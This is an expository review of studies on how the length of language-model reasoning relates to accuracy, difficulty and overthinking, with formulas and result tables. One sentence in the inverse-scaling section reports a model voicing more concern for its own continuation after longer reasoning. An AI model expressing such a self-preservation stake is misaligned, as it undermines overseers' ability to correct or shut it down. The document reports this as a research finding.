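In a word problem, no single number such as $n$ fixes the amount of work. Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, proposed that each question nevertheless has a minimum length, which they call its token complexity. According to their hypothesis, for question $i$ and a given model there is a threshold $\tau_i$ such that

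$$\text{the answer is correct} \iff t \geq \tau_i$$

where $t$ is the number of tokens in the response. The wording and format of the reasoning would then make no difference, provided it is reasonably informative.

To test this, they put each question to a model under 31 different instructions. Some set a limit on words, tokens or steps, and others asked for bullet points, bare equations, bad grammar or Chinese. They used five models from 2024, none of them a reasoning model, and three sets of 500 mathematics problems: MATH-500, a sample of GSM8K, and a sample from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. These are some of the MMLU-Pro results:

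| Instruction | GPT-4o: tokens | GPT-4o: accuracy | Llama 3.3 70B: tokens | Llama 3.3 70B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the final answer | 10 | 42% | 20 | 43% |
| Bullet points | 185 | 75% | 194 | 70% |
| No proper grammar | 189 | 79% | 217 | 68% |
| Only numbers or equations | 222 | 79% | 304 | 63% |
| Respond in Chinese | 326 | 75% | 363 | 74% |
| Be concise | 415 | 80% | 443 | 77% |
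| Think step by step | 586 | 81% | 552 | 74% |

Lee, Che and Peng describe the results as a universal trade-off curve between length and accuracy. GPT-4o roughly fits this description, since its accuracy rises steeply over the first 200 tokens and then hardly at all. Llama fits it less closely, scoring 70% with 194 tokens of bullet points but 63% with 304 tokens of equations.

The threshold rule correctly classified 90% to 97% of answers to individual questions as right or wrong, depending on the model and the test. On one MATH-500 problem, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right when it used more than about 53 tokens and wrong when it used fewer, with two exceptions among the 31 instructions. The thresholds also reproduced each instruction's overall accuracy with an average error of about 6% or less.

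These figures overstate the support for the hypothesis, because Lee, Che and Peng chose each threshold to fit the 31 answers and then scored it on the same answers. If a model gets a question right under every instruction, or under none, some threshold fits perfectly whatever the lengths were. Many questions must be close to one of these extremes, since GPT-4o solved 42% of the MMLU-Pro problems with no working. A stricter test would compare the threshold with a rule that ignores length and always predicts the question's more common outcome.

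If the thresholds are real, most responses are several times longer than they need to be. On GSM8K, GPT-4o wrote an average of 266 tokens when told to think step by step, while the average threshold was 24. On MATH-500 the figures were 635 and 172. But the threshold averages include zeros for questions that no instruction solved, so matching them would require identifying those questions in advance and skipping them. It would also require stopping exactly at the threshold on all the others, and Lee, Che and Peng think it unlikely that any prompt could do this.

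The threshold also depends on the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku had similar accuracy on GSM8K (97% and 95%), but Sonnet's average threshold was 18 tokens and Haiku's was 42. This suggests that a stronger model can solve the same problem in fewer written steps.

### Why there is a best length

Under the token complexity hypothesis, text beyond the threshold does not reduce accuracy. But the responses in that test were short, averaging at most 635 tokens. Several groups have studied a wider range of lengths and found that accuracy rises and then falls as responses get longer.

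A toy model shows how this can happen. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose a task consists of $T$ operations, which the language model splits evenly into $N$ steps. A step that covers many operations is more likely to go wrong, so each step carries a risk of $a(T/N)^2$. Each step also carries a fixed risk $b$, for example of miscopying a number. Over $N$ steps,

$$\ln(\text{accuracy}) = -N\left[a\left(\frac{T}{N}\right)^2 + b\right] = -\left(\frac{aT^2}{N} + bN\right)$$

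Take $T = 20$, $a = 0.01$ and $b = 0.02$. With 5 steps the accuracy is 41%, because each step attempts too much. With 50 steps it is 34%, because there are so many chances to slip. The best choice is about 14 steps, which gives 57%. Setting the derivative with respect to $N$ to zero gives the general result:

$$N^* = T\sqrt{\frac{a}{b}}$$

A task twice as large needs twice as many steps. A stronger language model has a shorter best chain only if its main advantage is in handling larger steps. If $a$ falls to a quarter of its value, the model can handle larger steps, and the best number of steps falls from 14 to 7. If $b$ falls to a quarter instead, each step is less likely to go wrong, and the best number rises to 28. Accuracy at the best length is 75% in both cases.

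Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, published a more detailed model of the same kind. In it, each step consists of choosing the next sub-problem and then solving it. The choice goes wrong with probability $\sigma$, which increases with $T$. In the simplest version, the solution goes wrong with probability $T/(NM)$, where $M$ is the largest number of operations the language model can handle in one step. Up to a constant factor, the accuracy is

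$$\left[\left(1 - \frac{T}{NM}\right)(1-\sigma)\right]^N$$

When the steps are small compared with $M$ and $\sigma$ is small, the logarithm of this expression is approximately

$$-\frac{T}{M} - \frac{T^2}{2M^2N} - \sigma N$$

The last two terms have the same form as the toy model, with $a = 1/(2M^2)$ and $b = \sigma$. The first term lowers accuracy but doesn't depend on $N$, so it doesn't change the best length. A stronger language model has a larger $M$ and therefore a shorter best chain. This conclusion depends on the theory's assumption that ability affects only the size of step a model can manage, not its risk of choosing the wrong sub-problem.

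In the toy model, the best step size is the same for tasks of all sizes, but in Wu and colleagues' model it grows with the task, because the risk of choosing the wrong sub-problem increases with $T$. The best number of steps in their model therefore grows more slowly than the task.

Wu and colleagues tested these predictions on sums, using the number of additions as the measure of depth. A sum such as 1+2+3+4+5+6+7 has six additions, which the model could do one at a time in six steps or three at a time in two. They trained versions of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on solutions of different lengths and used a control token to set the number of additions per step. Accuracy rose and then fell as the number of steps increased. The best number of steps was higher for longer sums and lower for models with more layers. The best step size also grew with the length of the sum, as predicted.

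On sums with 24 additions, one model scored 96% when it used 5 steps, 94% with 8, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24. Wu and colleagues then trained this model with reinforcement learning, using an outcome reward and starting from an even mix of solution lengths, and it moved towards the 5-step solution. So an outcome reward can shorten reasoning when shorter solutions are more often right.

Their evidence from larger models is weaker. They sampled 60 solutions of varied length to each of 30 hard competition problems and counted the reasoning steps. The most accurate length was 14 steps for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and 4 steps for one with 72 billion. In a separate set of 100 problems, the smaller model's best length had a correlation of 0.57 with difficulty, measured by how often the model got the problem wrong. But 60 solutions spread over many lengths leave only a few at each,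 so the length that looks best can easily be due to chance. The Qwen2.5 models also aren't reasoning models, and their solutions were far shorter than those of reasoning models.

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, reach a best length by a different argument. They treat a question as a choice among $A$ possible answers, which each step of reasoning narrows down. They first argue that the error in choosing among $m$ options grows as $m^{2/d}$, where $d$ is the effective number of dimensions in the model's internal representation of the text. With $N$ equal steps, each step has $A^{1/N}$ options, and the total error is at most proportional to

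$$N \cdot A^{2/(dN)}$$

This is smallest at $N^* = \frac{2}{d}\ln A$. For $A = 1000$ and $d = 3$, the expression is 100 with one step, 12.6 with five and 25.2 with twenty. A few steps remove most of the error because they replace one large choice with several small ones. Beyond that point, more steps add more chances of error than they remove. The formula is an upper limit on the error, so the true best length could differ somewhat. The best chain is also shorter for stronger models here, because their representations capture more of the relevant dimensions, which makes $d$ larger.

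The two theories make different predictions for sums. Twenty-five one-digit numbers have at most 226 possible totals, and 49 have at most 442. With $d = 3$, going from 24 additions to 48 therefore adds less than half a step in the formula of Nadgir and colleagues, whereas the number of steps doubles in the toy model. Wu and colleagues found that the peaks moved as the sums got longer, which fits a dependence on the number of operations better.

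Nadgir and colleagues also deny that the length of a trace measures how difficult a problem is. They argue that the largest possible gain from reasoning depends only on $A$ and $d$, not on the number of steps. But the best number of steps depends on the same two quantities. For a given $d$, a problem with more possible answers has a larger possible gain and a longer best chain, so their theory does link length to one kind of difficulty.

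Nadgir and colleagues varied the length of real reasoning chains by changing the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B made the fewest errors at intermediate lengths on GSM8K and MATH-500, and so did DeepSeek-V3 on most groups of AIME problems. The hardest group showed no clear best length, and the researchers say they chose the grouping to give the clearest signal. They don't regard these tests as proof that a best length exists.

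*Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) explains the best length as a balance between underfitting, when the chain is too short for the task, and overfitting, when it is longer than the training can support. With Qwen2.5-7B, the best length rose steadily from GSM8K through the five difficulty levels of MATH, and more capable models converged to shorter chains. The theories therefore agree on the direction of the effects of difficulty and capability, though they give different reasons.

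### Errors that become more likely along the chain

In the toy model, every step carries the same risk, wherever it comes in the chain. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argue that later steps are riskier. To continue a calculation, the model has to find the current state of the problem in its own earlier text, and they propose that attention does this less reliably as the text gets longer. They write the risk at step $i$ as $\varepsilon_0 + gi$, so the probability that $N$ steps are all correct is at most

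$$\exp\left(-N\varepsilon_0 - \frac{g\,N(N+1)}{2}\right)$$

Guo and colleagues used a puzzle in which the model has to put a row of 8, 12 or 16 items into a target order by swapping neighbours. Depth is the smallest number of swaps that solves the puzzle, so turning 3 1 2 into 1 2 3 has depth 2. GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles at depth 10 and 34% at depth 30. The formula gives nearly the same figures with $\varepsilon_0 = 0.02$ and $g = 0.001$, although they chose these values to fit the data. A constant risk of 0.02 would give 82% and 55%.

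Adding the same rising risk to the toy model makes surplus steps much more costly:

| Steps | Accuracy with fixed risk | Accuracy with rising risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 40% |
| 11 | 56% | 52% |
| 14 | 57% | 51% |
| 50 | 34% | 9% |

The best number of steps falls from 14 to 11, and a chain of 50 steps almost always fails.

Guo and colleagues tested twelve models, including the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy fell below 50% at a depth of 19 to 31 swaps, depending on the model. On puzzles deeper than 20 swaps, the models solved 17% to 42% unaided and 76% to 94% when they could call a program that finds the solution. All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, so these depths may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

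The evidence for the attention explanation is weaker than the evidence that risk rises. Guo and colleagues calculate that a model's total attention capacity is far greater than the puzzles require, so they attribute the limit to how reliably each step retrieves the current state. In five open models, attention became more spread out as the chain went on, and accuracy was lower when it was more spread out, with correlations between −0.68 and −0.74. But both change with depth, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other. Guo and colleagues estimate that the measured spreading accounts for only about 11% of the rise in risk. The rest would have to come from weaker attention to the most important tokens, which they didn't measure independently.

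Guo and colleagues also tried to rule out the possibility that models choose a bad length. Telling the models how many swaps the puzzle needed raised accuracy by 4 to 7 points, and encouraging them to reason for longer raised it by about 1 point. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 shortest solutions raised its accuracy by 0.9 points. Guo and colleagues take a gain of less than 3 points as a sign of a limit in the architecture. These results are evidence that length isn't the main problem on these puzzles, but they are consistent with the theory of Wu and colleagues, in which steps can fail even at the best length. The training result comes from a single small model.

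The addition experiment by Wu and colleagues offers some independent support for a rising risk per step. Their model was right 94% of the time with eight steps of three additions each. If the risk per step were constant, it would be right 0.94³, or 83%, of the time with 24 steps, and it should do better than that with only one addition per step. It actually scored 68%, though it may simply have learned the one-addition format less well.

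### Length and difficulty in practice

Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025), in *Critical Thinking*, studied which kind of difficulty calls for more reasoning. They chose ten tasks that can be described by a finite automaton, an abstract machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads its input. The automaton for parity, for example, has two states, odd and even, and makes one move per digit. Other tasks included checking whether brackets match, following directions on a grid, tracking shuffled objects and predicting the output of short programs. The automata gave two separate measures of difficulty, the number of states and the run length, which is the number of moves needed to reach the answer.

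They gave fifteen models no instruction about length, grouped the responses by number of tokens and looked for the length at which accuracy was highest, which they call the critical length. Every combination of task and model they studied had one, and it was higher for reasoning models than for ordinary ones. In the eleven models for which they report correlations, the critical length correlated on average at about 0.8 with run length and only 0.23 with the number of states.

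The correlation with run length was at least 0.60 in every model. The correlation with the number of states was low on average but varied widely, from −0.88 in one small distilled model to 0.84 in Qwen2.5-32B. The contrast is still consistent with the parity results. A model writes more when it has to update something many times, but having more possible states doesn't consistently require more text.

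Lee, Rush and Vafa then used the two measures to predict the critical length for new problems and kept only responses near it. This raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 from 94.3% to 97.0% and that of o3-mini from 96.3% to 97.5%, but left Llama-3.1-8B unchanged at 55.2%.

The peaks don't show that the extra text caused the errors, because the models determined the lengths themselves. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025), like Fatemi and colleagues, reports that wrong responses are much longer than correct ones. Harder questions could lead to both longer responses and more errors, even if the extra text does no harm.

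Comparing several attempts at the same question removes that problem. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) did this in *Don't Overthink it* and found that on mathematics tests, the attempt with the shortest reasoning was on average 2.2 to 15.7 points more accurate than a random one. Across all their tests, the longest attempts were 5.4 to 18.8 points worse than random ones. Length may not have caused the errors, though, because an attempt can become long after it has gone wrong, as the model tries to recover. The addition experiment by Wu and colleagues is better evidence that length itself can do harm, since they set the number of steps themselves, but it used tiny models and a single task.

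For the strongest commercial models, the evidence on length and difficulty comes mostly from token counts. In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.7 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 820 original problems, many of the models at several effort settings. They estimated each problem's difficulty from the models' own scores, using a statistical method from educational testing that places problems and models on one scale. The average number of tokens per problem grew roughly exponentially with difficulty, so equal steps in difficulty multiplied the tokens by about the same factor.

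A problem can rank as difficult on this scale without needing many reasoning steps. One problem in the test describes a letter dated October 1955 whose letterhead includes a ZIP code, and asks which building hosted the meeting mentioned in the letter. ZIP codes didn't exist until 1963, so the letter can't be what it seems. The problem is hard because a model has to notice this, but very little reasoning remains once it does. Exponential growth in token counts with difficulty therefore doesn't mean that the number of necessary steps grows exponentially. The token counts also include the text of the question and are averaged over all the models, so the trend could differ between models. Patel and colleagues show that models tend to write more on problems they get wrong, which is consistent with both useful extra work and fruitless searching.

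In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) used a task where they could count the necessary work exactly. A model had to find a path through a maze on a 30 by 30 grid. They measured difficulty as the number of operations that A*, a standard search algorithm, needs to solve the maze. They trained a transformer with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with a record of the A* search and its solution. They generated all the training mazes with Wilson's algorithm.

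On new mazes from the same generator, the model found a correct path 80% of the time, and the length of its trace roughly followed the number of A* operations. On mazes with a different structure, this relation weakened or disappeared. The model failed even on most grids with no obstacles, where it only had to move from start to goal. It solved 5 out of 100, and on some it kept writing until it reached the 32,000-token limit.

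Palod and colleagues conclude that the length of a trace reflects how far a problem is from the training data, not how much computation it needs, and that methods for shortening reasoning may therefore rest on a flawed premise. The first conclusion fits the results for this model, but the second goes too far. Their model learned to imitate the record of a single algorithm on a single kind of maze, and it clearly failed to learn the algorithm on the open grids. The length of a failed search need not match that of a successful one. Large models are trained on far more varied problems, and usually with reinforcement learning as well, so their traces may follow difficulty over a wider range. The experiment is still a reason to be cautious about reading a long trace as a sign of a deep problem, because an easy but unfamiliar problem can also produce one.

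## What the reasoning adds once the answer is within reach

To test whether the extra text in a trace helped, researchers can cut the finished trace at different points and have the model answer from what remains. The trace's length alone can't show this. In many traces the model could have given the right answer long before it stopped, and in some it had the right answer and then changed to a wrong one. It is less clear how much text a model could actually have left out, because these tests use the known answer to find the stopping point.

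### Cutting a trace short

Zhai and colleagues measured surplus reasoning with a truncation test, which works like this:

1. A model solves a problem. The researchers keep the trace only if the final answer is right.
2. A program divides the trace into $N$ steps. It cuts at blank lines and before words such as "So", "Wait" and "However", and joins any piece of fewer than 12 words to the one before it.
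3. The researchers give the model the problem and the first $k$ steps, followed by the marker that ends its thinking and the opening words of a final answer. The model may write at most 64 more tokens.
4. They repeat this with different values of $k$. The smallest $k$ that produces the right answer is $k^\star$.

The redundancy of the trace is then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{k^\star}{N}$$

If the first 5 of 20 steps are enough for the model to give the right answer, the redundancy is 75%. The definition does not require the model to still give the right answer at every later point where the reasoning could be cut.

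One MATH-500 problem gives the domain of log x² as x < a or x > b and asks for a + b. A logarithm needs a positive argument, so x can be anything except 0, which means a and b are both 0 and so is their sum. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 86 steps on this problem. The first contained the full argument, so the other 85, or 98.8% of the total, were redundant. In those steps, the model rederived the result in various ways, considered whether "log" meant the natural logarithm, tried treating the expression as a logarithm to base x, and returned to 0. At the other extreme, R1 used 45 steps on a problem about converting between number bases, and no shorter part of the trace was enough to reach the answer.

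### Redundancy in correct traces

Zhai and colleagues tested four open models on 60 problems from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500, collecting three traces per problem from each model. Of the 2,520 traces, 1,880 were correct. They also gave shortened traces to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that isn't trained for long reasoning, and asked it to work out the answer from the text alone.

| Model | Test | Average steps | Redundancy, same model answers | Redundancy, GPT-4o-mini answers |
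|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | GSM8K | 12.0 | 77.8% | 58.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MATH-500 | 21.3 | 69.0% | 58.2% |
| QwQ-32B | GSM8K | 23.0 | 92.5% | 59.7% |
| QwQ-32B | MATH-500 | 46.1 | 91.0% | 60.2% |
| R1 distilled, 7B | GSM8K | 5.5 | 67.5% | 34.1% |
| R1 distilled, 7B | MATH-500 | 32.4 | 61.3% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | GSM8K | 16.4 | 90.6% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | MATH-500 | 61.6 | 90.9% | 31.0% |

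When the model answered from its own shortened trace, redundancy ranged from 61% to 93%. In six of the eight rows, the first step alone was enough for at least half of the correct traces. When GPT-4o-mini answered instead, redundancy ranged from 31% to 60%.

The gap is widest for Qwen3, at almost 60 points. Zhai and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 is especially good at extracting answers from text in its own style. But Qwen3 may also be able to finish the calculation with little help from the text, which GPT-4o-mini can't do. In that case, the 91% partly measures what Qwen3 can do without the trace.

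A test with no trace would help distinguish between these explanations, but the procedure starts at $k = 1$. This also limits the redundancy score to at most $1 - 1/N$ for a trace of $N$ steps. The limit partly explains the distilled model's low score on GSM8K, where its traces averaged only 5.5 steps, of which it needed 1.5.

The R1 figure is also less certain than its narrow margin of error suggests. Zhai and colleagues' main result was 69%, but when they varied the rule for joining short pieces, they got about 76% on MATH-500 with every version, including the one used for the main result. They don't explain the difference.

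Redundancy was lower on harder problems. Between the easiest and hardest of the five MATH-500 levels, it fell from 72% to 59% for R1, from 95% to 85% for QwQ, from 94% to 83% for Qwen3 and from 73% to 46% for the distilled model. The average number of steps R1 needed rose from 1.6 to 19. Zhai and colleagues say that the total length of the traces grew even faster, but if it had, redundancy would have risen.

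They also deleted one step at a time while keeping the others. The answer changed for only 80 of 8,507 steps on MATH-500 (0.9%) and 125 of 3,042 on GSM8K (4.1%). A model couldn't necessarily drop 99% of its steps, though, because when two steps make the same point, the answer survives losing either one but perhaps not both. Later steps also tend to state the result, so the answer often remains in the text after a deletion. In QwQ's traces, the last 5% of the text was always enough to recover it.

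### What a forced answer draws on

An early right answer in truncation testing is not always a sign that the text so far contained the solution, although the method treats it as one. In one trace, R1 wrote 141 steps to count the ways of seating people around a table when some may not sit together. The first step only set up the calculation, yet R1 gave the right answer when forced to answer right after it. The rest of the calculation must have happened in the few tokens of the forced answer or inside the network, unless R1 had memorized the answer. The MATH problems have been public since 2021, so memorization is a real possibility.

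A model can do much more work in a forced answer when the limit on it is looser. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model after filling its thinking section with a sentence saying that it had finished thinking. Most of the working moved into the answer, and responses still averaged 4,502 tokens over six mathematics tests, compared with 6,105 when the model reasoned normally.

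The largest truncation study, *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026), has this problem because it allowed up to 4,096 tokens for each forced answer but counted only the thinking tokens before it. Unlike Zhai and colleagues' study, it also tested the models with no thinking trace. Without a trace, six open models averaged 69% on MATH-500, 37% on GPQA, 26% on LiveCodeBench and 13% on AIME. Much of MATH-500 therefore doesn't need a separate thinking section, so high redundancy there is unsurprising.

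### Waste and harm along the trace

Guan and colleagues used 963 questions from these four tests and took 16 traces per question from each model, or 92,448 in total. They cut each trace about every 256 tokens and generated 16 answers at every cut, so they could measure how likely a right answer was at each point. Write $P(k)$ for the share of right answers at cut $k$, $L(k)$ for the number of thinking tokens up to there, and $n$ for the end of the trace. They take $k^\star$ to be the earliest cut at which $P$ reaches its highest value, and define two measures:

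$$\text{surplus} = 1 - \frac{L(k^\star)}{L(n)} \qquad\qquad \text{loss} = P(k^\star) - P(n)$$

The first is the proportion of thinking tokens that came after accuracy peaked. The second is the drop in accuracy from that peak to the end of the thinking.

| Test | Surplus | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 78.8% | 1.8 |
| GPQA | 61.4% | 17.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 59.9% | 12.4 |
| AIME 2024–2026 | 57.2% | 4.9 |
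| Mean | 64.3% | 9.0 |

On average, 64.3% of the thinking tokens came after accuracy had first peaked, and final accuracy was 9.03 points below the peak. The test with the largest share of these surplus tokens had the smallest loss of accuracy. Surplus and loss need not rise together, because a model that reaches the right answer early and keeps it wastes tokens without losing accuracy, while one that overturns a right answer in its last paragraph wastes very few tokens but still fails. Across the 24 combinations of model and test, the rank correlation between surplus and loss was −0.33, which could be due to chance with so few combinations. Most late stretches of text did not change accuracy, but among those that did, decreases became more common relative to increases.

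Both averages are probably too high. One reason is that $k^\star$ is the best-looking of many noisy measurements. Suppose the true chance of a right answer is 50% at each of 20 cuts. With 16 answers per cut, the highest share will be about 73% on average, so the trace will seem to lose 23 points by the end even though nothing changed. Guan and colleagues measured the effect by using fewer of their answers:

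| Answers per cut | Surplus | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 74.7% | 11.07 |
| 8 | 69.1% | 9.87 |
| 12 | 66.2% | 9.34 |
| 16 | 64.3% | 9.03 |

Noise of this kind should shrink with the square root of the number of answers, and the losses in the table fit that pattern almost exactly. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of answers gives a loss of about 7 points, so most of the loss appears to be real. The surplus was also still falling at 16 answers, but it doesn't follow the pattern closely enough to extrapolate. The bias is largest where accuracy is far from both 0% and 100%, so it probably inflates the GPQA figure much more than the MATH-500 figure.

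The surplus also includes the whole of any trace whose forced answers are wrong at every cut, because the "peak" is then at the very start. That text was useless in hindsight, but producing it is different from continuing after finding the answer.

### Right answers that models abandon

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction for individual traces. They call overthinking verbose if the model had the right answer partway through and kept it until the end, and harmful if it had the right answer but its final answer was wrong. To find where the model first had the right answer, they cut the trace at different points, end each shortened trace with "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem," and generate one answer from each.

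Most of their tests combine images with text, but they also tested two open models on text alone:

| Model | Test | No reasoning | Full trace | Stop at first right answer | Harmful overthinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3 | AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| InternS1 | GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
| InternS1 | AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

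The column headed "Stop at first right answer" shows how many traces gave the right answer at least once, which is much easier than ending with it. The last column is always the difference between the two before it, because stopping at the first right answer changes the result only for traces that gave the right answer but didn't end with it.

GPQA questions have four options, so a model can often give the right answer somewhere along a trace by luck. Ten independent guesses would include the right option 94% of the time, and Qwen3's GPQA traces averaged 125 places where they could be cut. Successive answers along a trace are far from independent, so luck must contribute less than these figures suggest, but a model that wavers between the right option and a wrong one will eventually give the right one.

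Caldarella and colleagues reply that harmful overthinking was more common on questions without options (24%, compared with 11% on questions with options, in the tests with images), whereas guessing would produce the opposite pattern. This is reasonable, but only traces that end in a wrong answer can count as harmful, so the difference could also arise if the questions without options were harder.

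AIME provides better evidence because its answers are whole numbers of up to three digits, which a model will rarely guess correctly. On AIME, 80% of Qwen3's wrong traces had given the right answer at some earlier cut. But the sample may be tiny, because the AIME percentages don't correspond to whole numbers out of 30 problems, and the smallest sets that could produce them have 12 traces for Qwen3 and 18 for InternS1.

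To study such cases, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, controlled the length of the reasoning. They added the word "Wait" whenever the model tried to stop early and forced an answer once it reached its token budget. They tested a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, with budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens, and recorded each time the answer changed.

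They then read 80 cases in which a right answer had become wrong. In 54 of them, the model explicitly reconsidered the right answer and rejected it. On one counting problem, it had correctly reached 220 after 4,000 tokens, but by 8,000 it had noted that it might have counted some cases twice and changed the answer to 198. In 16 cases, the model tried a second valid method and made a mistake carrying it out. In the remaining 10, the text became repetitive and the answer changed for no clear reason.

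Their statistics are less reliable than these cases. They report that accuracy peaked at 55.8% with 12,000 tokens and fell to 54.9% with 16,000. But they used 60 problems and a setting that gives the same output every time, so each problem accounts for 1.7 points and a fall of 0.9 is impossible. They also count the changes from right to wrong between each budget and the maximum. This count can only shrink as the starting budget rises, but theirs grows from 31 to 83. Their conclusion that further reasoning does more harm than good beyond about 7,000 tokens depends on these counts.

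Adding "Wait" may also cause some of the harm, since the word implies that something is wrong. Zhou and colleagues respond that accuracy fell similarly among traces that grew long without an added "Wait". But those traces came from different problems, and the longest traces probably came from the hardest ones.

In the tests with images, Caldarella and colleagues had another language model classify the mistakes in 4,842 harmful traces. Most mistakes were misreadings of the image or faulty logic, and relatively few were calculation errors. In one trace about a food web, the tested model correctly answered that krill would decline if the gulls disappeared. It later changed its answer to herring, although by its own explanation herring would increase.

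### Comparing shorter and longer attempts

A simpler approach is to plot accuracy against length without cutting anything. Zhai and colleagues sorted each model's 450 responses on MATH-500 into ten groups by length. R1 was right 93% of the time in its third and fourth shortest groups and 44% in its longest. The distilled model's accuracy fell from 91% in its third shortest group to 24% in its longest. Accuracy in the longest group was higher for QwQ, at 73%, and Qwen3, at 84%. Zhai and colleagues conclude that long traces indicate trouble in R1 and the distilled model but are habitual in QwQ and Qwen3.

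Another possible explanation is the limit on response length, which was supposed to be 8,192 tokens for all four models. The longest groups of responses averaged about 4,500 words for R1 and 4,700 for the distilled model. That is close to what the limit allows in text full of formulas, so many of these responses may have been cut off before they reached an answer. But Qwen3's longest group averaged 8,898 words, which is more words than the limit has tokens, so the limit can't have applied to Qwen3 in the same way.

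Difficulty distorts such curves as well, because models write more on hard problems.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, reduced this problem by comparing shorter and longer reasoning on the same questions. In one set-up, they asked the model for different amounts of reasoning. In the other, they took five attempts at each question without specifying how much to reason, and ranked them from shortest to longest. They looked for tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer, a pattern they call inverse scaling.

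In their simplest task, models read that you have an apple and an orange and must answer how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2, but the researchers inserted up to five distractions between the statement and the question, such as remarks about probabilities or snippets of computer code. With numerical distractions, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but only 85–90% of the time when it reasoned at length. Its accuracy fell to about 80% when the distraction was code. With five numerical distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest attempts to 30% on its longest, although it didn't decline when the researchers set the amount of reasoning themselves. In the traces, the models kept returning to the irrelevant details, sometimes after considering the simple answer, and tried to use everything in the prompt.

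OpenAI's o3 was much steadier: as the researchers raised its reasoning effort, its accuracy held on problems with numerical distractions and rose on problems with code distractions. On logic puzzles, when the models chose how long to reason, longer attempts were less accurate for most of the nine models. When the researchers set the length, the results were noisy for five of them. This suggests that some of the drop in accuracy in the first case comes from reasoning that grew long because it had already gone wrong.

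In a third task, the models had to predict grades from several features. With more reasoning, they tended to move from sensible starting assumptions to features that sounded plausible but had little predictive value. A few examples in the prompt largely corrected this. When Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer on questions about self-preservation, it also expressed more concern for its own continuation.

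Gema and colleagues designed their main tasks to provoke failures, and found no such decline on ordinary arithmetic tests such as GSM8K. Their experiments therefore show that longer reasoning can do harm, but not how often it does.

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) repeated the comparison of five attempts on four other tests. Without distractions, longer attempts were less accurate on two tests and more accurate on the other two. When the researchers added misleading material that resembled relevant information, longer attempts were less accurate on all four tests for every model they tried, and the models used more tokens. Irrelevant material in the prompt thus seems to matter more than length itself. This matters in everyday use because search tools often give models loosely related documents.

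### Removing "wait"

If the surplus text consists mostly of second thoughts, preventing them should shorten the trace with little loss. In *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2026) divided the traces of open models into thoughts and mapped how they were connected. They conclude that models overthink mainly because they check too much and explore too many alternatives. On simple tasks, models that reason at length were five to twenty times slower than others, with no substantial gain. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that models lengthen their reasoning mainly by revising it, and that the number of times they write "Wait" grows in proportion to the length.

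Ding and colleagues tested this by preventing the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model from writing "wait", "hmm", "hold on", "okay", "alternatively", "maybe", "but" or "however". The model normally used such words about 106 times per response, and twice as often in wrong responses as in right ones. Inserting a single "wait" into responses that had none also raised the probability of another about a hundredfold over the next 20 tokens.

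Without these words, the model averaged 44.0% on six mathematics tests, compared with 43.9% before, and its responses were 31% shorter. Ding and colleagues conclude that the words aren't necessary for effective reasoning.

But they limited responses to 8,192 tokens, and the model's normal responses on the two AIME tests averaged more than 7,200, so many of them must have been cut off. Shorter reasoning then has an advantage unrelated to its quality, because more traces reach an answer. Even with this advantage, the model's scores under the ban fell on four of the six tests, including both AIME tests (from 21.8% to 20.1% and from 20.4% to 18.8%). If the limit were high enough for every trace to finish, the ban might well lower scores more. The result also comes from a single small model, which may gain less from reconsidering than a larger one would.

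### Stopping without knowing the answer

All the truncation results use information the model doesn't have. A researcher with the answer key can see that the first step was enough, but the model has to judge whether its answer is right, and checking is one way to do that.

An invented example shows how a useful check can look redundant. Suppose a model's first answer is right 80% of the time, and checking its work repairs three quarters of the wrong answers but spoils 2% of the right ones. Accuracy rises to 93.4%. Yet in 84% of the traces that end correctly, the first answer was already right, so a truncation test would classify the check as surplus in those traces. Checking every trace is still useful because the model can't identify in advance which ones need it.

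Zhai and colleagues tried to exploit the redundancy by stopping the reasoning as soon as two consecutive steps ended with the same number, assuming that the model had settled on an answer. On 450 of R1's MATH-500 traces, this rule cut the average length by 68%, from 1,369 words to 432, but accuracy fell from 72.5% to 32.5%. R1 often repeats an intermediate result before using it, so a repeated number doesn't mean the model has finished.

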